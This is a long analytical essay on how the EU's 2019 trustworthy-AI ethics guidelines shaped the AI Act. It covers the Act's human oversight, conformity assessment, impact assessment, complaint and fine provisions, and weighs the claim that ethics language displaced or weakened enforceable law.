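The certificate disappeared, and so did the Commission's voluntary label. Suppliers of high-risk systems now use the CE marking, mostly based on their own assessment. A practical argument against the certificate was the staff and time it would require. If an authority spent ten working days on each of 1,000 systems, it would need about 45 inspectors for a year, and companies would have to wait their turn. But legislators could have kept official assessment for a small group of systems, such as those that affect people's benefits or liberty.

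### The guidelines' place in recital 27

Recital 27 of the Act refers to the guidelines' "seven non-binding ethical principles for AI". The expert group had called these seven "requirements" and used "principles" for the four more abstract ideas behind them. In the Act, "requirements" means the legal duties in Articles 8 to 15, so the drafters had to use a different word for the seven.

The recital calls for applying the seven principles, "when possible, in the design and use of AI models", and for basing codes of conduct on them. A recital can help a court interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, and "when possible" gives companies wide discretion. A supplier of low-risk software can ignore all seven principles without breaching the Act.

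In June 2023 Parliament voted for an article that would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their best efforts to follow six of the guidelines' seven principles, all except accountability. Like Article 5 of the 2020 draft, it would have applied to AI of every risk level. The negotiators dropped the article and kept the recital. This was probably the biggest loss for those who wanted the guidelines to become law, although "best efforts" would have been hard to enforce against a company that could show it had made some small effort.

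### Human oversight, from a sentence to Article 14

According to the guidelines, human oversight "helps ensuring that an AI system does not undermine human autonomy" or have other adverse effects. The expert group distinguished between being able to intervene in every decision, monitoring the system as it runs, and deciding whether and when to use it. The less oversight people can exercise, the more testing the system needs.

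In the White Paper, the Commission repeated that remark almost word for word, including a grammatical error, and added examples. It suggested that perhaps only a human should be able to reject a claim for social security, while a system might reject a credit card application immediately if a person could review the decision afterwards. Someone might be able to switch off a driverless car, or its designers might make it stop when fog blocks its sensors.

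Parliament's Article 7 required "full human oversight at any time". Nobody can supervise an emergency brake this way, because it acts in a fraction of a second. Parliament also required that people be able to regain full control when needed, which would have been a more realistic standard on its own.

Article 14 of the Act requires a supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

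- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware that people tend to rely on a machine's output too readily (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, for instance with a stop button.

The 2019 checklist already included a question about the stop button. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

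Responsibility for the housing benefit tool would fall partly on the supplier and partly on the city:

| | Supplier | City |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Build in the means of oversight, or specify what the city must do | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Evidence | Technical documentation, instructions, test results | Training records, logs, the fundamental rights impact assessment |
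| Check before use | The supplier's own conformity assessment | The city's own impact assessment, whose results it sends to the authority |
| Check afterwards | Market surveillance authority | Market surveillance authority |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | Each member state decides whether, and how much, public bodies pay |

The authority can demand the supplier's documentation and, under strict conditions, its source code. For a small company the lower of the two maximum fines applies, so a supplier with a turnover of €4 million would pay no more than €120,000. The city might pay nothing if the national government has exempted public bodies. Such an exemption is defensible, since taxpayers would bear the fine, but it means the organisation that stops people's benefits faces a smaller fine than the company that wrote the software.

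The word "authority" in the city's duty matters because an inspector who needs a manager's signature to overrule the ranking, but not to follow it, will soon follow it by default. Time matters just as much, since an inspector with 300 flagged claims to check in a 35-hour week has seven minutes for each. The Act does not say how long a review should take, and it does not expressly require the city to count how often inspectors disagree with the software. An acceptance rate of 995 rankings in 1,000 could mean either that the ranking is excellent or that inspectors have stopped checking it.

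Courts can examine whether human oversight is meaningful in practice. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, and applied the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Those rules restrict decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so in that respect the GDPR is closer than Article 14 of the AI Act to the Commission's example of a benefit claim that only a human may reject.

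### Self-assessment without finished standards

For most uses in Annex III, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares the technical documentation with those requirements, and confirms that the development process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration and keeps the documents for ten years. If it later modifies the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the supplier has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for the product.

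A supplier's signed declaration falls well short of the objective check the Commission wanted in 2020. But a supplier that signs a false one can be fined or have to withdraw its product, while a firm that gave a false answer on the old checklist risked little more than embarrassment.

The supplier still has to know what counts as enough to comply. By October 2026 the only harmonised standard was on quality management, so no official standard explained how to show that oversight is "effective" or how representative data must be. If the standards bodies fail to deliver these standards, the Commission can write common specifications instead.

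Small suppliers may turn to free online tools, which have become an unofficial successor to the expert group's checklist. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) collected 45 such tools and examined 12 that were public, reasonably popular and based on the final text of the Act. One comes from the European Commission, and others from companies, non-profit organisations and universities. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

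The researchers invented six cases, including a CV-screening tool, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, ran each one through the eight checkers that use questionnaires, and analysed the 48 resulting reports. The checkers were better at assigning a risk class than at explaining what to do next. Many reports used uncertain language or restated a legal duty without specifying who should do what. Coverage was weakest for data governance, robustness, cybersecurity and fundamental rights impact assessments, which include some of the duties whose legal force had increased most since 2019.

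Tao and colleagues conclude that the checkers are useful only for early orientation and may give users a false sense of compliance. They did not study companies that had relied on a checker, so they did not measure this second effect. Their warning is still plausible, because a supplier with no lawyer will find it much easier to tick a box than to interpret Article 10.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

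Article 27 began as advice in the 2020 checklist, which recommended assessing the effect on fundamental rights first. A recital in Parliament's draft also said that public authorities should do this before using high-risk technology to support important decisions. In 2023 Parliament wanted to extend the duty to nearly all organisations that use high-risk AI. The final article covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

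Before it first uses the housing benefit tool, the city will have to describe:

- how, how long and how often it will use the tool;
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect;
- what specific harm they might suffer;
- how people will oversee the tool;
- what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how claimants can complain.

The city must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and publish a summary in an EU database, but it doesn't need the authority's approval. The article doesn't list the rights to consider, and the interviews by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights suggest that people in this field may well think of privacy and forget the right to social security. The AI Office must provide a template, which could prevent this by covering each article of the Charter.

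A private employer that buys recruitment software has no duty under Article 27 to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, though an unsuitable system could shut someone out of work for months. The Act's penalties are also weaker here, because Article 27 is not on the list of provisions with a maximum fine of €15 million. Each member state has to decide how much to fine a city or bank that skips the assessment.

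### Complaints, explanations and compensation

Under Article 85, anyone with reason to believe that somebody has breached the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. They do not have to be the victim, so a charity could complain using evidence from many claimants. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. Parliament's 2020 draft would have required it to carry out a compliance assessment whenever someone reported a suspected breach.

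Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that made a decision about them using a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the city stopped a family's benefit partly because of the ranking, it would have to explain the software's role and the main elements of its decision. If it only sent an inspector, it might argue that the effect was not significant. The family could cite the Hague District Court's view of SyRI's risk reports in reply.

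It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 before December 2027, because the article is outside the chapter whose duties the Omnibus postponed but depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system. For now, the GDPR is a safer basis for claims. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. The company had to give any information it considered a trade secret to the court or the data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

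The Act gives no right to compensation like the redress in Parliament's Article 13, and the directive on AI liability was withdrawn, so people who are harmed have to rely on other laws. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes it easier to obtain evidence. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost job opportunity. The rejected applicant still has to sue under discrimination law, with whatever evidence the new records provide. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, which may be more realistic when each person has lost only a little.

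### Fines and the state of enforcement in late 2026

| Breach | Maximum fine for larger companies | Start of the power to fine |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | August 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3 per cent | August 2026 |
| Failing to tell people that they face a chatbot | €15 million or 3 per cent | August 2026 |
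| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | €15 million or 3 per cent | December 2027 |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1 per cent | August 2025 |

The higher of the two amounts applies in each row. Several of these powers are already in force, so the National Law Review (2026) was right to warn companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause.

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate the national authorities that would enforce the Act, and many, including Germany's, missed the deadline. The Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office, whose powers the Omnibus widened. A supplier may therefore deal with the Commission if its product runs on its own general-purpose model, and otherwise with a national authority.

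The Act's duties on human oversight and representative data do not apply yet, so no authority can have fined a company for breaching them, and courts have had no chance to decide what "effective" oversight means in Article 14. The judgments against Uber and Dun & Bradstreet rest on the GDPR, which had applied for almost five years when the Amsterdam court ruled.

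## Whether values language displaces or weakens enforceable law

The expert group published its guidelines in April 2019. The duties for high-risk systems that grew out of them will apply from December 2027, more than eight and a half years later. Some critics think the EU's preference for talking about values helps explain both the delay and the weakness of the duties.

The charge that values language displaces enforceable law and the charge that it dilutes such law need different evidence. The displacement charge is that ethics took the place of law for a time, as companies steered a debate about principles that drew attention away from binding rules and produced nothing anyone could enforce. The dilution charge is that legislators put values into the AI Act, a law modelled on product safety, so suppliers and technical committees decide what the values require and the people affected can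 claim very little.

### Ethics washing and ethification

Thomas Metzinger accused the expert group of ethics washing but still signed its guidelines. His slides from March 2019, on the European Parliament's website, define the term as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. This definition depends on motive, which outsiders can rarely prove. But a debate can delay a law even if everyone taking part means well, so the effect is worth examining separately.

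"Ethification" is a broader term for the spread of appeals to ethics in law, policy and business, and the growing importance of ethics committees, advisory groups and checklists. Casiraghi (2023) takes it from an article he wrote with Niels van Dijk and Serge Gutwirth. The term does not imply a bad motive, though ethicists too can have an interest in expanding the role of ethics. It fits Metzinger himself rather well, since in the same slides he proposed spending 12.5 per cent of the EU's AI investment on a European ethics hub and a network of universities.

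Ben Wagner's 2018 essay "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation" offers some criteria for telling serious ethics from ethics used to avoid regulation. Outsiders should take part early and often, and someone independent should check compliance. The organisation should explain its decisions and justify its choice of values. Its ethics should not replace human rights, and it should make clear how its commitments relate to the law. The guidelines do quite well by these criteria, since they went through public consultation and are based on rights. But they fail on independent checks and only half meet the criterion on law, because the group put legal compliance first without explaining what it involves.

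### Industry's share of the expert group

The argument that values language displaces enforceable law begins with the expert group's membership. In *No red lines*, an article based on interviews with members, Klöver and Fanta count 23 company representatives among the 52 experts, or 26 if lobbying associations are included. They count only four ethicists and ten representatives of consumer and civil rights groups. In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, Fanny Hidvegi, a member of the group, and her colleague Daniel Leufer refer to "a majority of business representatives".

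That is an exaggeration, since even the higher count gives business exactly half the seats. Metzinger's slides also give 23 members from companies, 19 academics and 10 people from civil society. The list of members in the December 2018 draft suggests that the 23 already includes people from five business associations. Business therefore held between 44 and 50 per cent of the seats.

Some companies could also influence the group in more than one way. Ursula Pachl, representing the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the software company SAP was in effect present three times: through its own expert, through the lobby association DigitalEurope, and through the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection. In March 2018, three months before the Commission appointed the experts, the European Group on Ethics had warned that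 letting industry or any other group dominate the debate could exclude wider interests.

Smuha replies that the group adopted its documents by consensus, so no members could impose their views on the others. Consensus did prevent members from adding text that others opposed, but it also meant that industry could keep prohibitions out without a majority, because a prohibition needed everyone's agreement to stay in. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but with business holding up to half the seats, supporters of a prohibition could hardly count on winning it.

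### What changed between the draft and the final guidelines

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of proposing "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits. According to Klöver and Fanta, they held several workshops and proposed areas including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial recognition, and AI that conceals what it is. Metzinger says industry representatives then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Pachl says Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, also pressed for this. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists.

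Both accounts come from people who lost the argument, but the accounts agree with each other, and nobody seems to have publicly denied them. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl's statement on the day of publication, praises the group's diversity and does not mention red lines.

The terms "red line" and "non-negotiable" were deleted before the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its draft for public comment on 18 December 2018, so comparing the two published versions does not reveal the change. The draft instead listed "critical concerns", and the group admitted that its members disagreed about how serious these were.

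| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Governments should never score citizens systematically; smaller schemes should be open and ideally let people opt out | No "never"; scoring needs a clear justification and must be proportionate; the warning now covers private companies |
| Automatic identification | A strong concern unless existing law or core values clearly warrant it; assume that people have not consented | Existing law must clearly warrant it; the assumption about consent has gone |
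| Hidden AI | People always have to know whether they are dealing with a machine | People should always know |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for Parliament's call for a binding position, and a remark that such weapons might spare children | The same support without the remark |
| Long-term risks | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving general AI, with a footnote on each | A short paragraph; the examples are in one footnote, which adds that many people find them unrealistic |
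| Conflicts with no acceptable trade-off | No set way to deal with conflicts | The system should not go ahead in that form |

The group weakened its draft most on scoring, where it deleted the sentence closest to a red line, which said that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". A few pages later, the draft had treated scoring as a danger "especially" when authorities used it disproportionately, and the group resolved this inconsistency in favour of the weaker version. But the final text is slightly firmer than the draft on weapons and trade-offs. Metzinger acknowledged the change on trade-offs in his slides, just below the line about the missing red lines.

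The group cut most of the draft's section on long-term risks, including warnings that artificial consciousness might create large amounts of suffering and that AI able to improve itself might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had been careful. Klöver and Fanta write that the section disappeared completely, which slightly overstates the change, since a paragraph survived with a recommendation to keep reviewing the subject.

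According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed, so industry pressure is a poor explanation for this cut. Their account supports Smuha's observation that the sharpest disagreements often cut across stakeholder groups. It does not settle the question of red lines, where the members who spoke publicly did blame industry.

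There was also open pressure on the wording. The Center for Data Innovation (2019) objected to the draft's negative tone and said the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". Smuha reports that other commenters found the draft too optimistic. Many of these comments were public, but members argued about red lines in private, and the public learned of that argument only because members talked to journalists.

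### Whether the debate cost legislators time

The group's second task was to recommend policies, including new laws. Klöver and Fanta report that the group paused its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting these proposals, and Pachl said that even the preliminary talks had been heated. The journalists concluded that the pause suited DigitalEurope and its companies, which gained more time before any binding rules.

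They did gain some time, but probably not much. In the December draft, the group expected to deliver its policy recommendations in May 2019, and it published them on 26 June. The pause may have made the recommendations less thorough, but it delayed them by less than two months. An earlier report would also have gone to the same outgoing Commission, since European elections took place that May and von der Leyen's Commission, which had to decide whether to legislate, took office in December.

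The content of the recommendations counts more strongly against the charge that values language displaces law. Smuha notes that the group called for exploring binding rules on the critical concerns. It also wanted the EU to consider compulsory traceability, audits and advance oversight for AI that can significantly affect people's lives, and it recommended a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale. Less than three months after publishing guidelines without red lines, the same 52 people asked for a red line in law. Members may have found it easier to agree on a request to legislators than on a text that their own companies would be expected to follow.

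DigitalEurope's Bonefeld-Dahl defended the process by arguing that companies, public bodies and citizens should try out the assessment list in practice, because only real-life testing can reveal unforeseen consequences. This is sensible advice for a checklist, but applied to legislation it could delay a law for a long time, since there is always more to test. But the Commission published the White Paper in February 2020, ten months after the guidelines and five months before the group finished revising the list.

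Klöver and Fanta also report Metzinger's complaint that politicians use ethics for show, and they mention Germany's Data Ethics Commission as an example. Six months later, the commission proposed binding rules in five levels, with bans at the highest. The commission does not fit the complaint, and its case shows how hard it is to recognise ethics washing while a committee is still at work.

Better evidence of displacement comes from October 2020, when 14 member states recommended voluntary labels and self-regulation for AI as an alternative to much of the law. The Commission considered a voluntary labelling scheme in its impact assessment for the 2021 proposal but chose binding rules for high-risk systems. Still, the high-risk class might have been larger if the governments had not pushed to keep it small.

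The EU had a similar argument earlier about biotechnology. Casiraghi describes how the Commission set up a committee of six ethics advisers in 1991, when it wanted a competitive biotechnology industry and many citizens were worried about the risks. The following year, the Green politician Hiltrud Breyer wrote that public-interest groups saw the committee as "a tranquilizer pill for public opinion". Casiraghi also cites scholars who think such bodies helped defuse conflicts of values between member states.

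But the advisers did not stop legislators from passing binding rules. In 1998 the EU adopted a directive on biotechnological inventions that forbids patents on human cloning and on industrial uses of human embryos, and gives the successor to the 1991 group a role in evaluating ethical questions. Similarly, in the United States, a national commission published three principles for research on human subjects in 1979, and a common set of federal rules followed in 1991. On this record, ethics bodies can both calm the public and prepare the ground for law.

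### A text that nobody could enforce

The guidelines were unenforceable. Access Now supported their aims but thought they could only be a first step, and it worried that too much attention to ethics would distract from turning the principles into law. It argued that a company can write off a breach of an ethical principle as collateral damage, whereas human rights "command respect and adherence in all circumstances". It asked the Commission to map the laws that already applied to AI, find the gaps, update enforcement and set red lines. Access Now answered the expert group's warning against box-ticking by saying that open reflection is fine once a company has ticked every box for legal and human rights compliance.

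The group had tried to rule out this danger. In both versions it wrote that the guidelines were not meant to replace regulation or deter anyone from introducing it. According to Agence Europe's *Prudent guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, it left the question of new or revised laws to its second report. These statements are good evidence of what the group intended, but little evidence of how companies and governments would use the text. A minister who wants to avoid legislation can still cite voluntary guidelines despite the disclaimer.

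Access Now also weakened its own warning by conceding that the step from voluntary commitments to regulation "should be more straightforward" because the group had based its principles on the Charter. This is roughly what happened, since the Commission later traced the Act's minimum requirements to the guidelines.

Elettra Bietti defends ethics on different grounds in her 2020 paper "From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing". She argues that companies that use ethics as decoration and critics who dismiss it as decoration both make the mistake of treating it as a tool for getting something else, such as a good reputation or freedom from regulation. She thinks moral philosophy is also a way of asking which rules would be justified. Critics need an answer to that question too, since a group like Access Now needs reasons for where to draw the red lines it calls for. Bietti's argument supports ethics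 as a form of inquiry, but it gives much less support to a corporate checklist that nobody outside the company will see.

### From deleted red lines to bans

In April 2019, Metzinger predicted that only the next Commission could realistically develop convincing red lines (extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*). The White Paper contained none. In January 2021, more than 60 civil society organisations called for red lines, and that April the Commission proposed four prohibitions. The final Act has eight, and the Omnibus added two more.

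Of the four areas that Metzinger and Bergmann marked out, only scoring now faces a fairly complete ban, which covers private companies as well as public authorities. The AI Act bans facial recognition with exceptions for the police. For AI that conceals what it is, the Act requires disclosure, although it also prohibits some manipulative systems. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it exempts military uses.

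Even the ban on social scoring requires some judgement. It applies if a score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. A city would probably break it by refusing someone a nursery place over unpaid parking fines, but might not by withdrawing their parking permit. Few of the Act's bans are red lines in the strict sense of leaving nothing to weigh.

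The bans do show that Metzinger and Bergmann's project was feasible. Legislators defined prohibited uses, and industry had to accept them. The bans have also held up better than the duties. When the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, the prohibitions stayed in force, and legislators added to the list. A delay is easier to justify for documenting data than for ending the social scoring of citizens.

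But this does not prove that the deletion in the guidelines did harm. A longer list in 2019 would not have been binding, and the bans were adopted without it. The wording of the guidelines was also a poor predictor of what became law. The group weakened its text on scoring, a practice that is now illegal, but kept a strong statement on hidden AI, which companies only have to disclose. There are too few cases to isolate the effect of a single document, and campaigners, Parliament and news from abroad all influenced the result. Firm red lines from a group that was nearly half industry might have made the bans broader, or brought them into the White Paper a year earlier. Companies might equally have refused to sign, leaving the Commission with a split group and no agreed principles to build on.

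Metzinger was right to call the guidelines short-sighted about long-term risks, which EU law later addressed too. In 2019 many members of the expert group thought general AI unrealistic. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code of practice that helps them comply lists loss of human control among these.

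### The complaint that ethics had vanished

A year after accusing the EU of using ethics to avoid law, Metzinger complained that it had dropped ethics. Two months after the White Paper appeared, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the expert group, wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that any substantive ethical position had been "purged" from the White Paper. In their view, the Commission had previously used ethics to make an investment strategy look better.

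They objected that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results and that members learned about the White Paper from the press. They also complained that it ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, and that it said nothing about autonomous weapons, although Parliament had voted 566 to 47 to call for negotiations on a ban. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

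They were a little unfair about weapons, because the Commission had said that the White Paper did not cover military uses, and defence is mostly a matter for member states. Their complaint about being ignored is more convincing, but it counts against the claim that values language displaces law. If the Commission wrote its plans for legislation without waiting for the ethics experts, their work can hardly have delayed it.

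They most liked the proposal to assess high-risk systems before sale, which is an enforceable legal duty. They saw it as a way to get developers to build ethics in from the start. But they thought the division into high-risk and low-risk sectors was far too crude, and feared that companies would bring harmful products into Europe that nobody had clearly labelled high-risk. Although they wrote as defenders of ethics, much of what they wanted was a wider and stricter law. The White Paper used fewer ethical terms than the guidelines partly because the Commission had turned most of the seven requirements into proposals for legal duties.

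### Rights in the form of product requirements

The criticism that values language weakens enforceable law starts with the kind of law the Commission chose. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the proposed AI Act to EU product safety law, whose basic method dates from the 1980s. Under that method, legislators set broad goals for products such as toys, standards bodies fill in the details, and manufacturers declare that their products comply.

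In a 2025 article, Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, a former member of the expert group, argue that this method is ill-suited to protecting fundamental rights. A toaster that passes its tests is about as safe in one city as in another, but the housing benefit tool's effect on claimants' rights depends on what each city does with the ranking. A supplier testing the software before sale cannot know what each city will do, and no test can establish whether a city has a good enough reason to search the records.

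The Act partly meets this objection. Cities have duties of their own, including the fundamental rights impact assessment, and the Charter still applies to them. Product law also has an advantage over individual rights because it does not depend on victims coming forward. A rejected job applicant who never learns that software ranked her too low cannot sue, but an authority that finds the fault can order the supplier to correct the software or take it off the market, which also helps every later applicant.

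Nathalie Smuha, Karen Yeung and five co-authors argued for individual claims in their 2021 response to the Commission's proposal. They wrote that for AI to be "legally trustworthy", the law should hold the right people responsible for harms and wrongs, give those affected effective means of enforcement, and let the public take part in decisions. The proposal gave individuals no right to complain, a serious omission in a law that the Commission presented as protecting fundamental rights. Legislators partly repaired it by adding the rights to complain and to an explanation.

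Yeung and Smuha, who made these criticisms, had both worked with the expert group, Yeung as a member and Smuha as its coordinator. Two years after defending the guidelines, Smuha was asking for more enforceable law than the Commission had proposed. Their work on ethics does not seem to have weakened their support for regulation.

### Suppliers and committees as interpreters

Someone has to decide what "appropriate" human oversight or "sufficiently representative" data means in a particular product. Critics who say values language dilutes the law object that the wrong people decide. The guidelines had drawn the same criticism. *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024) calls "trustworthy AI" an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word that unites people because each can give it a different meaning. For example, supporters of green growth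 and people who want the economy to shrink can both campaign for "sustainability". Similarly, engineers could take "trustworthy" to mean reliable while ethicists took it to mean just.

They do not regard this vagueness as a failure, since it held the coalition together. Their objection is that one partner usually gets to fill in the meaning, and they argue from the text of the guidelines that this was industry. They give three reasons:

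- Ethics arrives late. Companies innovate, and ethics then puts out the fires.
- The guidelines discuss conflicts between ethical principles but not between ethics and profit. When Amazon's experimental recruitment software turned out to disadvantage women, fairness conflicted with the company's interest in screening CVs cheaply.
- The "you" in the assessment list is a manager. Questions such as whether "you" assessed the scope of "your" data sets make no sense to a job applicant or a junior employee.

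The last reason is the strongest, because anyone can check it against the list. The first relies on a selective reading, since the group also recommended considering ethics from the start of development. Stamboliev and Christiaens add that the guidelines leave no room to ask whether a project should go ahead, but the group wrote that some systems should not go ahead. Stamboliev and Christiaens also treat ethics and industry as two camps, although they admit that the boundary is blurred. Bergmann, who worked for Zalando, helped to write the red lines, and two academics led the resistance on long-term risks.

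Their analysis covers the guidelines, so it supports the dilution charge only where the Act keeps the same arrangement. The Act keeps it in part, because for most high-risk uses the supplier still judges its own compliance, although an authority can now check its answers and impose fines. In a 2025 chapter on the final Act, Smuha and Yeung argued that it delegates critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or redress. They doubted that it would protect people as well as promised. This is a prediction, since the duties they discuss do not apply yet.

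The word "trustworthy" has almost no legal effect in the Act. It appears in the statement of the law's purpose, and no company can be fined for being untrustworthy. Legislators left smaller words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" vague, and asked standards bodies to make them precise.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected much of the real rule-making to happen in the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations of national standards organisations. Consumer groups and trade unions may comment on their drafts but have no vote. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of the 143 members of the committee writing the AI standards came from companies or consultancies. By that count, business had a slightly larger share than in the expert group, whose text did not have the legal effects that the standards will have.

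The fraud ranking treated private and housing association tenants equally by two measures, but honest private tenants were about twice as likely as honest housing association tenants to face an investigation. If a standard required only those two measures, a supplier that followed it could presume that it had met the corresponding duty in the Act. The committee that wrote the standard would have settled a political question about fairness, and few of the honest tenants would hear of it.

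Legislators lack the technical knowledge to write such details and cannot update a statute every year, as defenders of this approach usually point out. The Commission also asked the standards bodies to involve civil society and to draw on expertise in fundamental rights, and it can refuse to recognise a poor standard. These controls would work better if representatives of the affected people could afford to take part. A tenants' association, unlike a large company, probably cannot pay an engineer to spend weeks on committee work.

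### Open terms in court

The best argument for open terms is that judges can apply them to technology that nobody foresaw. The EU's first data protection directive dates from 1995, before Google existed. A detailed statute from that year would almost certainly have missed the problem raised by Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who wanted Google to stop showing links to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property for debt. In 2014 the Court of Justice read the directive's general terms in the light of the Charter's rights to privacy and data protection, and held that people can ask a search engine to remove such results.

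Judges can examine standards too. In a 2016 Irish case, the Court ruled that it could interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. In 2024 it decided that two non-profit organisations were entitled to free access to toy safety standards because the public has an interest in knowing the law. A claimant's lawyer should therefore be able to read the AI standards for free and argue that one of them conflicts with the Charter. National authorities must also respect the Charter when they apply the Act, so a court could rule that "appropriate" oversight of a benefit system must give claimants a real chance to be heard.

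All this depends on somebody bringing a case. Costeja González could do so because the 1995 directive gave him rights over his own data and an authority to complain to. Under the AI Act, the tenant whom the software wrongly flags can complain that representative data or effective oversight is missing, but she has no right to demand either. She could ask a court to interpret those terms if they mattered to a claim she had under national law or another EU law, such as a discrimination claim. Otherwise, suppliers challenging their fines will probably bring the first cases on what the terms mean. The judges will hear why suppliers found a duty too vague or too expensive, possibly without any evidence from the people it was meant to protect.
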